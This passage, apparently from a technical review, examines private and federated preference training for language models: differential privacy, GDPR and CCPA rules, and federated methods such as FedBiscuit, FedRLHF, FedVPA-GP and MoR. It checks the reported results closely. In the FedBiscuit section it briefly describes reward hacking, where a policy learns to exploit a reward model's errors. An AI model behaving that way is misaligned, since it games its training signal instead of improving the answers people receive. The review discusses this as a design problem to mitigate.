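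Cho and Sun protect the whole record, including the prompt. They limit each record's effect on the gradient, add noise, and train only the last layer of the reward model. Developers can then use the reward model in any way without weakening the privacy guarantee, provided that they don't return to the original data. Trained on 32,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, the reward model correctly predicted 58.9% of choices at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and 59.7% at $\varepsilon = 2$. Cho and Sun didn't test a version without noise, so it is unclear how much the privacy protection reduced accuracy overall. Policies trained privately on the same data did worse, at 52% to 53%.

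Jain and Bhattad (2026), in *Privacy Without Regret*, add the noise later, when a reward model picks the best of several answers. They prove that above a certain $\varepsilon$ this privacy does not make the results any worse, because the same noise also makes the system less likely to exploit errors in the reward model. The privacy loss can still add up over many answers.

Another option is to release synthetic preference data. Gao and Yang (2026), in *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment*, designed a method that keeps some of the disagreement between users:

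1. It represents each pair by the difference between the embeddings of the chosen and rejected responses, and sorts the pairs into five clusters, with noise added.
2. It trains a small private reward model on each cluster.
3. For each of many public prompts, a language model writes five answers. The method draws a cluster at random, in proportion to its size, and that cluster's reward model picks the best and worst answers as a new preference pair.

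Llama-3-8B trained on the synthetic data had a win rate of 60.3% at $\varepsilon = 4$ and 61.5% without noise. On the real data, noisy training reduced the win rate from 59.1% to 45.8%. Membership attacks on models trained with the synthetic data did about as well as guessing. But the win rate depends heavily on the model that writes the answers. With a different one, it was only 42.3% at $\varepsilon = 4$, below the 45.8% from noisy training on the real data.

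These results are encouraging for shared models but less so for personalisation, because the guarantees mostly cover one record rather than one person. Variational preference learning can still work when 25% of a user's answers are reversed, but that rate gives each answer an $\varepsilon$ of $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$. Over eight answers from one user, the total $\varepsilon$ is 8.8, so the reported answers could favour one description of the user over another by $3^8 = 6{,}561$ to one. Strong protection for the whole set of answers would also hide what the system needs to learn about the user. It is more promising to train the base rewards with differential privacy and keep each user's weights on their own device.

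Noise also makes small groups harder to serve, because a method that limits the effect of any one record can learn little from a few records. Gao and Yang discard clusters with too few records, which could remove the minorities that personalisation is supposed to help.

### Storing less, and trusted hardware

Developers can also keep less data by deleting a user's choices after computing the weights, or by storing ratings without the conversation. Replacing account names with random identifiers helps less, because the text may still reveal who wrote it.

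Trusted hardware protects data during training by keeping it encrypted in memory. It also lets outsiders verify which program the processor is running, so users could check that a server will use their choices only for an approved purpose. They would still have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the program, and researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from such chips. The hardware doesn't limit what the finished model reveals, so developers would still need differential privacy.

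### What the law requires

Privacy law does not always require explicit consent for training. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company that processes personal data must have one of six legal grounds, which include consent and legitimate interest. European Law Blog's *A Tempting Shortcut* explains that a company relying on legitimate interest must define a real and lawful interest, show that the processing is necessary for it, and show that people's rights don't outweigh it. In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board, which represents the national regulators, accepted that this ground can in principle cover AI development and deployment, but each case must be assessed individually.

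The rules are stricter for data that reveal health, religion, political opinions and similar matters. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the use of such data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. The EU's Court of Justice has held that the article also covers data that reveal these facts indirectly. Wu and colleagues' description is therefore more accurate for a question about Parkinson's disease than for a preference between two styles of code.

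On 21 October 2026, EU governments agreed a negotiating position on changes to the GDPR, which the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). A new Article 88 bis would confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interest when they develop and operate AI. The changes aren't law yet, and the European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026).

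The Paypers, in *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, reports the privacy group noyb's view that the proposal would presume companies have an overriding interest. European Law Blog instead finds that the existing test would remain, though lawmakers would settle part of it in advance. The proposal's word "operate" would extend it to people's prompts and interactions with a chatbot, and so presumably to their feedback. But a separate new exception for sensitive data would not cover data that users give an AI system while using it.

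Reports also differ on random identifiers. The Paypers reports that the proposal would narrow the definition of personal data, while White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that it would stay the same. According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), the definition would stay, but a new article would clarify that the same data can be personal for one organisation and not for an independent recipient with no realistic way to identify anyone. This helps explain the difference between the reports. A chatbot company that can match the identifiers to accounts would still hold personal data.

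California's Consumer Privacy Act relies mainly on notice and the right to opt out. Businesses must tell people what they collect and why, and keep their use of it reasonably necessary and proportionate. People can have their data deleted, stop its sale and limit some uses of sensitive information. The law requires consent in some cases, such as using data for a purpose people would not reasonably expect, but it does not generally require explicit consent for training on users' data.

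Consent is also easier to obtain than Wu and colleagues suggest, at least when users are paid. All of Zaman and Garimella's participants agreed to share their complete ChatGPT histories, although people who volunteer for such a study may care less about privacy than most.

Federated learning could affect whether pooling is lawful in Europe, where processing counts as necessary only if no suitable alternative would interfere less with people's rights. If federated training worked about as well at a reasonable cost, a company would find it harder to justify collecting everyone's choices on one server.

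## The first federated designs: many users, one consensus (2024–2025)

The first federated systems for preference data kept users' choices off the server, but most were designed to learn what users have in common. Federated direct preference optimisation, FedBis and FedBiscuit all produce one policy for all users. FedRLHF lets each client train towards its own reward, but later papers dispute whether this provides any personalisation.

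### DPO inside federated averaging

The simplest design runs DPO inside FedAvg. In *OpenFedLLM* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024), each client takes ten DPO steps per round on its own preference pairs and sends back only a low-rank adapter, which has 4.2 million parameters compared with the whole model's 6.7 billion. Ye and colleagues avoided a separate reward model because it would add a second training stage. They also considered reinforcement learning too unstable, since repeating a failed run across many clients takes substantial resources.

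The test used a 7-billion-parameter model and five clients, two of which took part in each of 100 rounds. On MT-Bench, which scores chat answers out of 10, the starting model averaged 4.05. Training on one client's share of UltraFeedback raised this to 4.35, and federated training to 4.52. On HH-RLHF, the share of harmful requests that the model refused rose from 16% to 31% with one client's data and to 39% with FedAvg.

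More data clearly helped, but the test provides little evidence about disagreement, because the researchers divided UltraFeedback among the clients at random. Federated DPO is also designed to minimise the same average loss as DPO on pooled data, so it favours the majority in the same way. Ye and colleagues warn that different cultural and ethical values will be hard to combine in one shared model, and suggest grouping clients with similar values.

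### FedBis: a selector that labels new pairs

Wu and colleagues wanted to reduce the work that clients do. An ordinary reward model scores two responses separately, and training must keep both computations in memory. FedBis replaces it with a binary selector, a language model that reads the prompt and both responses together and outputs "A" or "B". The full procedure has five steps:

1. A small language model on the user's device writes two responses to each of the user's prompts, and the user picks one.
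2. The client trains the selector on these choices for 30 steps. Each pair appears in both orders, so the selector gains nothing by favouring whichever response comes first.
3. The server averages the clients' selectors, as in FedAvg, and starts another round.
4. After the last round, the server takes prompts of its own and has a language model write several responses to each. The selector labels every possible pair, so four responses give six labelled pairs.
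5. DPO trains the language model on these labels.

The policy therefore never trains on the users' own prompts. A selector doesn't score individual responses, so its choices can be inconsistent. It might pick A over B, B over C and C over A, which no reward model could do.

FedBis discards disagreement in step 4. In the 70/30 example, a well-trained selector gives A a probability of 0.69. The server keeps only the more probable answer, so it labels every such pair in favour of A, and the policy's training data omits the contrary 31%.

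### FedBiscuit: several selectors and a vote

Wu and colleagues saw two weaknesses in FedBis. Clients with different preferences update the shared selector in conflicting ways, which slows training. The policy may also learn to exploit the selector's mistakes instead of writing better answers, a problem called reward hacking. FedBiscuit addresses both by training an odd number of selectors, usually three or five, as separate adapters on one language model.

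Each selector first gets 50 warm-up rounds with randomly chosen clients, which makes the selectors slightly different from one another. The server then sorts the clients into groups and repeats the sorting every 50 or 100 rounds:

1. The server sends all the selectors to every client.
2. Each client measures each selector's average loss on preference pairs that it has set aside for validation, and reports the results.
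3. The server assigns each client to the selector with the lowest loss. A client with losses of 0.62, 0.48 and 0.55 joins the second group.
4. If a group is too large, the server moves some of its clients to selectors that suit them less well, until the groups differ in size by at most one client.

Between sortings, each selector trains only on its own group. The groups must be equal in size because a selector with few clients would learn little, yet its vote would count as much as any other selector's.

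The selectors vote on each pair of responses to the server's prompts, and the majority decides the label. If three selectors each mislabel 20% of pairs and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong about 10% of the time. But the selectors start from the same language model, so they probably share many mistakes. The server labels the responses before DPO begins, so the policy can still learn from wrong labels, but it can't keep adapting its responses to exploit the selectors' errors, as it could in reinforcement learning.

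FedBiscuit's two purposes conflict, because grouping makes the selectors differ in taste and voting then treats those differences as errors. Suppose 100 clients follow the 70/30 example and FedBiscuit groups them as well as it can. One group then holds all 30 minority clients and three from the majority, and its selector gives A a probability of 0.26. That selector has correctly learned that the minority prefers B, but the other two outvote it every time.

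Equal groups can also distort the vote, much as electoral districts can. With three groups of 33 or 34 clients, a minority of fewer than 17 can't form a majority in any group. But bad sorting could split 34 clients evenly between two groups of 33, giving them a majority in both and letting them outvote the other 66.

There is also a question about how much the selectors learn after the warm-up. The published formula for updating selector $u$ in round $r$ is

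$$\phi_{u,r+1} = \Big(1-\sum_{m} p_m\Big)\phi_{u,r} + \sum_{m} p_m\,\phi^m_{u,r}$$

where the sums cover the sampled clients in that selector's group, $\phi^m_{u,r}$ is the version that client $m$ returns, and $p_m$ is that client's weight among all clients. With 53 equally weighted clients, two returned selectors would move the server's copy only 4% of the way towards their average. For three selectors with five clients sampled per round, the 350 rounds after the warm-up would add up to about 11 full FedAvg updates, compared with 50 during the warm-up. Unless the software scales these updates up, most of the learning happens before the grouping starts.

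### A benchmark with little conflict

Wu and colleagues built the first federated benchmark for preference training from two public datasets.

| | Summaries | Questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Reddit posts with compared summaries | Reddit questions with users' answers (SHP) |
| Preference pairs | 92,858 | 260,814 |
| Clients | 53 | 200 |
| How pairs are divided | By the worker who judged them | By topic, unevenly |
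| Pairs per client | 1 to 12,985 | 260 to 4,393 |

The summary half of the benchmark is valuable because its clients are real people. But these workers met regularly to agree on standards, and Wu and colleagues conclude that differences in preference matter little there. The question-and-answer clients are artificial. Each is a random mixture of 18 topics, so one client might have many questions about cooking and few about law. The preferred answer is the one that got more likes on Reddit, and no two clients share a question.

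Clients in this second half therefore differ mostly in what they ask, not in how they would judge the same pair. Different forums may reward different kinds of answer, but a selector can adjust for this based on the topic in the prompt.

### Selectors help, but grouping is a toss-up

For the summaries, the selectors trained for 500 rounds with five clients per round. Auto-J, a language model that acts as a judge, then compared the policies' summaries of 6,553 posts with human-written ones. Each cell below gives the win rate for a Gemma-2B policy and then for a LLaMA-2-7B policy.

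| Model used as selector | FedBis | FedBiscuit, three selectors | FedBiscuit, five selectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2, 0.5 billion parameters | 86.7% / 89.6% | 78.5% / 83.3% | 74.0% / 82.0% |
| Gemma, 2 billion | 77.3% / 86.2% | 83.8% / 91.3% | 83.1% / 89.9% |
| LLaMA-2, 7 billion | 82.6% / 91.9% | 81.9% / 90.8% | 79.3% / 90.5% |

Before preference training, the two policies won 67.3% and 76.8% of comparisons. Training with any of the selectors improved on these rates, while federated DPO gave 49.0% and 77.0%. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to the training responses. Federated DPO uses responses from the clients' datasets, whereas FedBis and FedBiscuit use responses the policy itself wrote, which makes the labels easier to learn from. This explanation is plausible, but it does not concern how to serve users who disagree.

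FedBiscuit with three selectors beat FedBis only when Gemma was the selector. Five selectors did worse than three in all six comparisons, although a larger panel should be harder to exploit. One likely reason is that the selectors share 500 rounds, so each of five gets about a fifth of the training a single selector would. Larger selectors weren't reliably better either. For the Gemma policy under FedBis, a Qwen selector with 1.5 billion parameters gave 82.5%, four points below a Qwen selector a third of its size.

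The question-and-answer test used AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4's answers as the reference and a correction for length. Wu and colleagues tried three sets of unlabelled training examples: Reddit questions with two responses each, the same with four, and prompts from the SafeRLHF dataset. The best results were:

| Method | Gemma-2B | LLaMA-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 2.4% | 4.8% |
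| Federated DPO | 3.3% | 5.0% |
| FedBis | 4.6% | 5.3% |
| FedBiscuit, three selectors | 4.1% | 5.6% |

Wu and colleagues' conclusion that FedBiscuit is the better method for this task is too strong. With three selectors, it beat FedBis in only three of the six combinations of policy and training examples. Three of the six differences are also smaller than the reported margins of error, which are around 0.3 points for each result.

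None of these tests measures whether a particular client likes the resulting policy, and none includes a selector trained on pooled data for comparison. The experiments therefore show that federated preference training can improve a policy, but not how much quality is lost compared with pooled training, or whether it helps people with unusual tastes.

### FedRLHF: local rewards and a shared policy

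Fan, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *FedRLHF*, move reinforcement learning itself onto the clients. Client $k$ trains its copy of the policy towards

$$R_k(s,a) = R_k^0(s,a) + \lambda H_k(s,a)$$

For a chatbot, $s$ would be a prompt and $a$ a response. $R_k^0$ is a basic reward such as fluency, $H_k$ is the user's own feedback, and $\lambda$ sets how much the feedback counts. Each client takes several reinforcement-learning steps per round, and the server averages the results as in FedAvg. The feedback and any local reward model stay with the client.

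The shared objective is the average of the clients' expected rewards, $J(\theta) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k J_k(\theta)$ for $K$ clients. The policy $\theta^*$ that maximises it is best on average but may not be best for any one client. If two users give opposite feedback and everything else is equal, their changes cancel, as Anna's and Ben's did when they had the same number of pairs.

After $T$ rounds, Fan and colleagues bound the expected gap between this best shared policy and the average $\theta_{\mathrm{avg}}$ of the policies from all rounds:

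$$\mathbb{E}\big[J(\theta^*)-J(\theta_{\mathrm{avg}})\big] \le \frac{L}{\mu T}\big(J(\theta^*)-J(\theta_0)\big)+\frac{G^2+\sigma^2}{2\mu K}+\frac{L}{\mu}\lambda H_{\max}$$

Here $L$ limits how fast the gradients can change, $G$ limits their size, $\sigma^2$ limits their noise, and $H_{\max}$ is the largest possible feedback. The constant $\mu$ comes from the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition, which requires the gradient to be large whenever the policy is far from optimal, so training can't get stuck at a poor solution. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that this condition is a strong assumption for reinforcement learning.

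The first part of the bound shrinks with more rounds and the second with more clients, but the third shrinks with neither. Since $L$ is at least as large as $\mu$, the third part is at least $\lambda H_{\max}$. For a chatbot that gives one response to each prompt, the feedback can add at most $\lambda H_{\max}$ to the reward. The theorem therefore allows a final policy that gains nothing from feedback, even if the best policy would get the highest rating from every user. To guarantee a gap of at most $\varepsilon$, the proof requires $\lambda H_{\max} \le \mu\varepsilon/(3L)$, so the feedback can add at most a third of the permitted error to the reward.

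The proof also omits a term that matters when users disagree, which measures how far each client's copy moves from the shared policy during local training. The stated reason is that the learning rate is small, but at the learning rate in the theorem, the term isn't small, and it doesn't shrink as more clients join. FedRLHF may still converge in practice, but this proof doesn't establish the stated rate.

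### The price of personalisation

Fan and colleagues measure personalisation by $P_k$, the average KL divergence between client $k$'s policy $\pi_k$ and the shared policy. A second theorem limits how much worse the shared policy can be at earning the basic reward:

$$J_g \ge \frac{1}{K}\sum_k J_k^0(\pi_k) - C\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_k\sqrt{P_k}, \qquad C = \frac{2\sqrt2\,(R_{\max}+\lambda H_{\max})}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

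$J_g$ is the shared policy's average basic reward across clients, and $J_k^0(\pi_k)$ is what client $k$'s own policy earns. $R_{\max}$ is the largest basic reward, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. If the total reward per step is at most 1 and every $P_k$ is 0.01, the shared policy can fall short by at most 0.28 when only the current step counts ($\gamma = 0$). At $\gamma = 0.9$ the limit rises to 28, which is not a useful bound because no policy can earn more than 10 in total.

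Fan and colleagues conclude that as $\lambda$ grows, $P_k$ rises in proportion to $\lambda^2$ and shared performance falls in proportion to $\lambda$. Their proof gives only upper limits on both changes, so putting more weight on personal feedback could leave shared performance unchanged, for instance if everyone's feedback agreed.

### Film ratings and film reviews

Their first experiment treated ten users of the film site MovieLens as clients and predicted whether each would rate a film at least 4 out of 5. A program derived noisy feedback from the users' real ratings. Over five rounds, average accuracy rose from 62.9% to 77.7%. The rank correlation between predicted and actual preferences ranged from 0.06 for one user to 0.61 for another, so the system learned some people's tastes much better than others'.

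Fan and colleagues report an overall accuracy of 77.7%, which they define as a weighted average of the clients' accuracies, yet the final accuracies they report for individual clients range from 55.5% to 75.3%. An average can't exceed its highest component, so either the 77.7% is wrong or the two sets of figures measure different things.

The shared model in this experiment received each user's identifier as an input, so it could make different predictions for different people without a separate model for each, much as group robust preference optimisation does with group labels. This is personalisation, but it comes from the identifier rather than from the local rewards.

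In the second experiment, five clients trained GPT-2 to write film reviews, with about 10,000 IMDb reviews each. The reward was

$$R_k = \lambda_k R_{\text{sentiment}} + (1-\lambda_k) R_k^0$$

where $R_{\text{sentiment}}$ measures how positive the text is and $R_k^0$ how fluent it is. The five clients had $\lambda_k$ values from 0.1 to 0.9. Their average reward rose from about 0.52 to 0.68 over five rounds. After about 1,500 samples, the federated version earned more than a centralised one. This came from a single training run, and the two curves are comparable only if both versions used the same mix of weights.

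Fan and colleagues present the clients' different results as evidence of personalisation. The combined reward followed sentiment closely for clients with a high $\lambda_k$ and fluency for those with a low $\lambda_k$. But the formula guarantees this even if every client uses the same policy. A review that scores 0.8 for sentiment and 0.5 for fluency gets a combined reward of 0.53 at $\lambda_k = 0.1$ and 0.77 at $\lambda_k = 0.9$. The rise in sentiment and fall in fluency for the client with the highest $\lambda_k$ are more informative. However, all five clients wanted fluent, positive reviews and differed only in emphasis, so the experiment didn't test opposite preferences.

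### One model or many?

Later papers describe these systems as less personal than their designers do. Kim writes that FedRLHF trains a single global language model. This is correct as a description of the algorithm, which returns one set of parameters and replaces the clients' local copies with each new broadcast. In a paragraph added to the conference version of *FedRLHF*, Fan and colleagues defend the claim to personalisation. They argue that each client adapts the shared policy to its own feedback in every round, and that clients can in practice keep partly fine-tuned parameters or personal embeddings.

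A FedRLHF client can get a personal policy by keeping its last local copy, which amounts to the local adaptation that helped Ben. But the published algorithm has no step for keeping that copy, and the convergence theorem covers only the shared policy.

Kim also writes that FedRLHF was found to perform worse as users' preferences become more varied, and Kim and colleagues repeat the claim. The FedRLHF paper doesn't support it. None of the paper's experiments varies how much clients disagree, and its theorem about $\lambda$ concerns the weight given to feedback, not how much users' feedback conflicts.

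Federated DPO has no separate reward model and averages the clients' policies directly. FedBiscuit has several selectors that can represent different tastes, and loses the differences only when it turns their votes into one set of labels. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (Koo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes both methods as imposing a single reward model, which is not exact for either.

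That loss would be fairly easy to avoid. The server already has information on which selector suits each client, so it could use each selector to label a separate training set and train one policy adapter per group. A client could also keep its group's selector on its device and use it to choose between several answers. Either change would serve groups rather than individuals and still leave out any minority too small to shape a selector. Kim and colleagues later fine-tuned FedBiscuit's selectors for individual clients, while Koo and colleagues gave a shared selector a description of each user.

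## Federated designs that keep users' preferences apart (early 2026)

Between February and May 2026, four research teams published systems that adapt centralised methods to work without pooling preference data. FedVPA-GP gives each client a latent vector, MoR routes between clients' reward models, FedMOA adjusts the weights of several reward scores, and FedPDPO gives each client private layers.

| System | Clients share | Clients keep | Final policy |
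|---|---|---|---|
| FedVPA-GP | A selector, an encoder, and the mean and variance of their latent vectors | Preference pairs, and the weights they give to other clients | One policy that takes a latent vector as input |
| MoR | A router, and scores for the server's answers | Preference pairs and, in the later version, reward models | One policy for everyone |
| FedMOA | The policy, and the names and weights of their rewards | Training data | One policy for everyone |
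| FedPDPO | A low-rank adapter | Preference pairs, output layer, reward head and a second small adapter | One policy per client |

### A latent vector on each client

FedVPA-GP, which Koo and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, combines the binary selector of FedBis with variational preference learning. A client's latent vector $z$ helps to decide which of two responses the selector picks. One round of training has five steps:

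1. The server sends the current networks to five or ten of the clients.
2. On each client, a language model reads a prompt with both responses. The client takes the model's internal state at the end of each response and subtracts the rejected response's state from the chosen one's.
3. An encoder turns this difference into a mean and a variance for each of the 32 entries of $z$, and the client draws $z$ from that distribution.
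4. A small network $f$ turns $z$ into an adjustment to the selector's scores for "A" and "B", and the client trains on its own labels for 30 steps.
5. The client returns its networks, along with the average mean and variance of its latent vectors. The server averages the networks, counting every client equally.

The adjustment in step 4 is a simple addition:

$$\text{scores}(A, B \mid z) = \text{scores}_{\text{base}}(A, B) + f(z)$$

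The language model itself stays frozen. Clients train only low-rank adapters and about 0.9 million extra parameters, and the server stops after 50 rounds.

### Why scarce data make the vector collapse

Koo and colleagues also built FedVPL, which simply runs variational preference learning inside FedAvg. In their plots, the latent vectors of clients with different preferences stayed mixed throughout training. This is the posterior collapse that Kim and Kim found in the centralised version, and Koo and colleagues argue that federated training makes it worse.

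One reason they give is that each client has few labels. The divergence penalty applies once to each client's vector, while the benefit of a good vector grows with every label it helps to predict. In the 70/30 example with $\beta = 1$, the benefit of a vector that always identifies the user's group exceeds the penalty only when the client has at least three labels. But Koo and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.01, where one label is enough, so the penalty is unlikely to be the main cause in their experiments.

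Their other reason is more convincing. A centralised encoder is trained on data from many users and can learn how they differ, but each client trains only on its own pairs. If all of those pairs reflect one preference, the client can fit them by changing the shared network, without using $z$. The server then averages these changes with those from clients whose users have different preferences.

### A prior made from other clients

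The usual prior pulls every client's vector towards zero. FedVPA-GP replaces it with a mixture of the distributions that other clients reported in the previous round:

$$p_{\text{mix}}(z) = \sum_j w_j\, \mathcal{N}(z;\, \mu_j, \sigma_j^2)$$

Suppose $z$ has one entry and a client's distribution has mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5. The divergence of this distribution from the usual prior is 2.32. If the mixture instead contains one client with the same distribution and one centred at −2, with equal weights, the divergence from the mixture is 0.69. Raising the matching client's weight to 0.9 reduces it to 0.11. A client can therefore keep a strong preference with only a small penalty if another client has reported a similar one.

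Each client learns its own weights $w_j$ and doesn't send them to the server. It keeps a trainable score for every other client in the mixture, adds random noise, and converts the results into weights that sum to 1. This procedure, called Gumbel-softmax, makes the client try different mixtures while still letting gradient descent adjust the scores.

The clients may have little time to learn these weights. With 100 clients and ten per round, each client trains in about five of the 50 rounds, and any given other client appears in its mixture about once every two full runs. The prior also can't start the separation by itself, because if every client reports a vector near zero, the mixture is near zero too.

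### Prototypes at right angles

A second addition forces the vectors apart. FedVPA-GP keeps $M$ reference points, called prototypes, which start at right angles to each other. After each round, the server sorts the clients into $M$ groups by their average vectors, using a balanced form of k-means, a standard clustering method. It then assigns one prototype to each group, and the clients add this term to their loss:

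$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{orth}} = \|z - p_{\text{assigned}}\|^2 + \gamma\, \|PP^\top - I\|^2$$

The first part pulls a client's vector towards its prototype. The second part keeps the prototypes, which are the rows of $P$, perpendicular to each other, and so treats two preferences as unrelated. Kim and Kim's method for the centralised case instead pushes users with opposite preferences in opposite directions.

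Koo and colleagues set $M = 2$ because they knew their data contained two kinds of preference, and they left larger values to future work. Plots of the trained vectors show two clean clusters, partly because the loss would pull clients towards two separate points even if the server had assigned them at random. The better evidence is that the clusters match the clients' actual preferences, which the server didn't know.

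After the federated rounds, the server trains the policy centrally. The policy generates pairs of responses to prompts from HH-RLHF, the selector labels each pair using a client's $z$, and DPO trains the policy on those labels, with the same $z$ as an extra input to the policy. FedBiscuit merges its selectors' choices by vote at this stage, whereas FedVPA-GP keeps clients' preferences separate, so changing $z$ can change the policy's answer.

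### Helpfulness clients and harmlessness clients

In the main test, half the clients held only HH-RLHF pairs that annotators had judged by helpfulness, and the other half held only pairs judged by harmlessness. GPT-4o compared each trained policy's answers with those of the same model before preference training. Each cell gives the helpfulness win rate, then the harmlessness win rate.

| Model and method | 10 clients | 50 clients | 100 clients |
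|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2 0.5B: federated DPO | 48.1% / 77.3% | 43.1% / 69.2% | 41.5% / 67.2% |
| Qwen-2 0.5B: FedBiscuit | 48.9% / 75.1% | 44.2% / 71.5% | 42.3% / 69.4% |
| Qwen-2 0.5B: FedVPL | 62.2% / 84.6% | 54.2% / 78.1% | 53.1% / 77.3% |
| Qwen-2 0.5B: FedVPA-GP | 66.5% / 89.2% | 58.3% / 84.1% | 55.2% / 82.3% |
| Gemma-2B: FedBiscuit | 51.7% / 82.5% | 46.2% / 78.1% | 43.4% / 76.1% |
| Gemma-2B: FedVPL | 66.8% / 89.2% | 56.4% / 84.3% | 53.3% / 80.4% |
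| Gemma-2B: FedVPA-GP | 73.2% / 96.3% | 64.5% / 95.1% | 60.2% / 92.5% |

FedVPA-GP performed best throughout. With Qwen and 10 clients, it beat FedBiscuit by 17.6 points on helpfulness and 14.1 on harmlessness. Every method performed worse when the same data were split among more clients.

FedVPL already achieved most of the gain over FedBiscuit. With Qwen and 10 clients, the mixed prior and the prototypes account for only 4.2 of the 17.6 points gained on helpfulness. This is odd if FedVPL's latent vector had collapsed, because the system would then have amounted to a single shared selector. Either the vector retained some useful information, or another difference between the systems explains much of the gain.

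In an ablation, adding the prototypes to FedVPL improved both win rates. The mixed prior also helped, and the two together did best.

Another test used ten clients for training and ten new ones for evaluation, with both kinds of preference equally represented in each set. The encoder inferred $z$ for each new client from that client's pairs, without any retraining. FedVPA-GP's win rates fell only slightly, from 65.3% to 63.2% for helpfulness and from 94.3% to 91.2% for harmlessness. FedVPL's fell from 56.2% to 49.3% and from 83.8% to 75.2%, leaving it below FedBiscuit on harmlessness. The new clients had the same two kinds of preference as the old ones, so the test doesn't show how well the methods would work for a client with a third kind.

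Uneven group sizes made little difference to FedVPA-GP. When only two of ten Qwen clients held helpfulness pairs, its helpfulness win rate was 64.9%, compared with 66.5% for equal groups. When only two held harmlessness pairs, its harmlessness win rate was 87.2%, compared with 89.2%. FedBiscuit lost nearly five points in both cases.

This robustness is hard to explain if balanced clustering means groups of equal size. The server would then have to group three of the eight majority clients with the two minority clients and pull all five towards the same prototype. The clustering may allow somewhat unequal groups, or the prototypes may matter less than they appear to in the ablation.

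### Whether the clients disagree

The two halves of HH-RLHF contain different prompts, so no pair gets opposite labels from a helpfulness client and a harmlessness client. A single selector that reads the prompt could therefore, in principle, satisfy both groups. The two criteria did conflict to some extent in the HyRe experiments, but the test resembles users asking different questions more than users disagreeing about the answers. Kim and colleagues later built a benchmark in which simulated clients follow opposite rules, such as preferring elementary or doctoral-level explanations.

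The judging doesn't separate the two preferences either. GPT-4o uses the published prompt to choose the response that is "more helpful and harmless", regardless of which client the response is for. A policy that answered ordinary questions well and refused dangerous ones would win on both measures without adapting to any client.

The number of comparisons is also unclear. The paper's appendix lists the smaller GPT-4o mini as the default judge and limits each evaluation to 30 samples, which would give a standard error of about nine points. The reported margins are only one to three points, so the main results probably rest on more comparisons. Koo and colleagues did not train a version on pooled data, so the experiments can't measure how much quality is lost by leaving the data with the clients.

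### What the latent vector can express

The published formula for the selector has a more basic problem, because $f(z)$ depends on the client but not on the responses. Suppose the base scores favour the first response by 0.5, and a client's $z$ adds 1 in favour of whichever response is in position "A", the first position. The selector picks the first response by a margin of 1.5. If the responses swap places, the base margin becomes −0.5 and the adjusted margin becomes 0.5, so the selector picks the other response. The adjustment favours a position, not helpful or harmless text. Ordinary variational preference learning avoids this because its reward network combines $z$ with the content of the response.

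During training, $z$ can reduce the loss by passing on the correct answer instead of capturing the client's tastes. This is possible because the encoder computes $z$ from the same pair whose label the selector must predict, and its input already depends on which response the client chose. For Qwen, Koo and colleagues hide the base scores in about half of the training steps to make $z$ carry the whole signal. On those steps, $z$ helps mainly by revealing whether the chosen response was "A" or "B". A client's average $z$, which the server can use later, no longer contains that information.

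The software may do more than the formula describes. The policy-training algorithm loads a component from the selector that adds $z$ to the text's embeddings, which could let $z$ affect how the selector evaluates content. If it does, the design can represent real differences in taste; otherwise, the gains must have another source.

### Routing between clients' reward models

MiCRo's router weighs reward heads that one server trained on pooled preference pairs. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Replacing Parameters with Preferences*, instead train a router to choose between reward models that belong to different clients. Their system, Mixture-of-Rewards (MoR), is for vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The clients' reward models can have different architectures, which FedAvg could not average.

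In the February version, clients upload their reward models to the server, and every client downloads the full set. They then use FedAvg to train a router that weights the models so that the mixture predicts each client's own preference pairs. In the May version, the reward models stay with the clients, so no client can compute the mixture. The router has to learn something else:

1. Each client trains a reward model on its own pairs and rescales the scores to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
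2. The clients use FedAvg to train a router that reads a prompt and a response and predicts which client they came from.
3. The server's policy writes several answers to a public question. For each answer, the router picks one client, and that client returns a score.
4. Group relative policy optimisation makes answers more likely if they score above the average for that question, and less likely if they score below it.

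Different clients may score the two answers to a question, which can distort the comparison in step 4. Suppose client A gives the first answer 0.5 and client B gives the second answer 0.8. Training favours the second answer, even if both clients prefer the first (A would have given the second answer 0.2, and B would have given the first 1.0). Rescaling makes the clients' scores similar on average but doesn't prevent such reversals.

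The router also learns which client's data an input resembles, not what the person asking wants. Lu and colleagues illustrate disagreement with a driving photo that one client wants described in full, while another wants only a short warning about hazards. The router receives the photo, the question and the answer, but nothing about the user. Even if it could tell the two clients apart, both would get the same policy, because MoR keeps preferences apart only while it collects rewards and merges them when it trains the policy.

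The router continues to learn during policy training. The server treats the choice of reward model as a bandit problem, trying different models to find out which work best, and scores each choice by whether the training objective improves. Both versions of the paper give the feedback as 1 when the objective fails to improve and 0 when it improves. This is probably an error, since it would train the router to choose unhelpful reward models. Even with the values swapped, a rising objective shows only that the policy is earning more reward, not that the chosen model scores responses well.

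The February experiments used three clients, which had medical images, images containing text, and images that needed detailed descriptions, respectively. When all the reward models had the same architecture, a language model acting as judge gave MoR average scores of 8.58, 9.06 and 8.15 on the three types of image, and FedAvg 8.25, 9.05 and 8.08. MoR's advantage was clearer when the architectures differed and one client had a weak model. MoR then scored 7.73 for detailed descriptions, compared with 4.97 for averaging all the clients' rewards.

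These experiments include a reward model trained on everyone's pairs, which is rare in this literature. It scored 6.94, 8.62 and 7.40, and one of the single-client models scored higher in every area. More data should not normally lower scores, so the result reflects how the pooled model was trained more than the value of pooling.

In the May version, the clients held multiple-choice questions about images from the MME-RealWorld benchmark. One client had questions about diagrams, another had questions about books, maps and posters, and the third had questions about position. The table gives accuracy on these three categories and on all eleven categories tested.

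| Method | Clients' categories | All categories |
|---|---|---|
| Policy before preference training | 76.4% | 62.4% |
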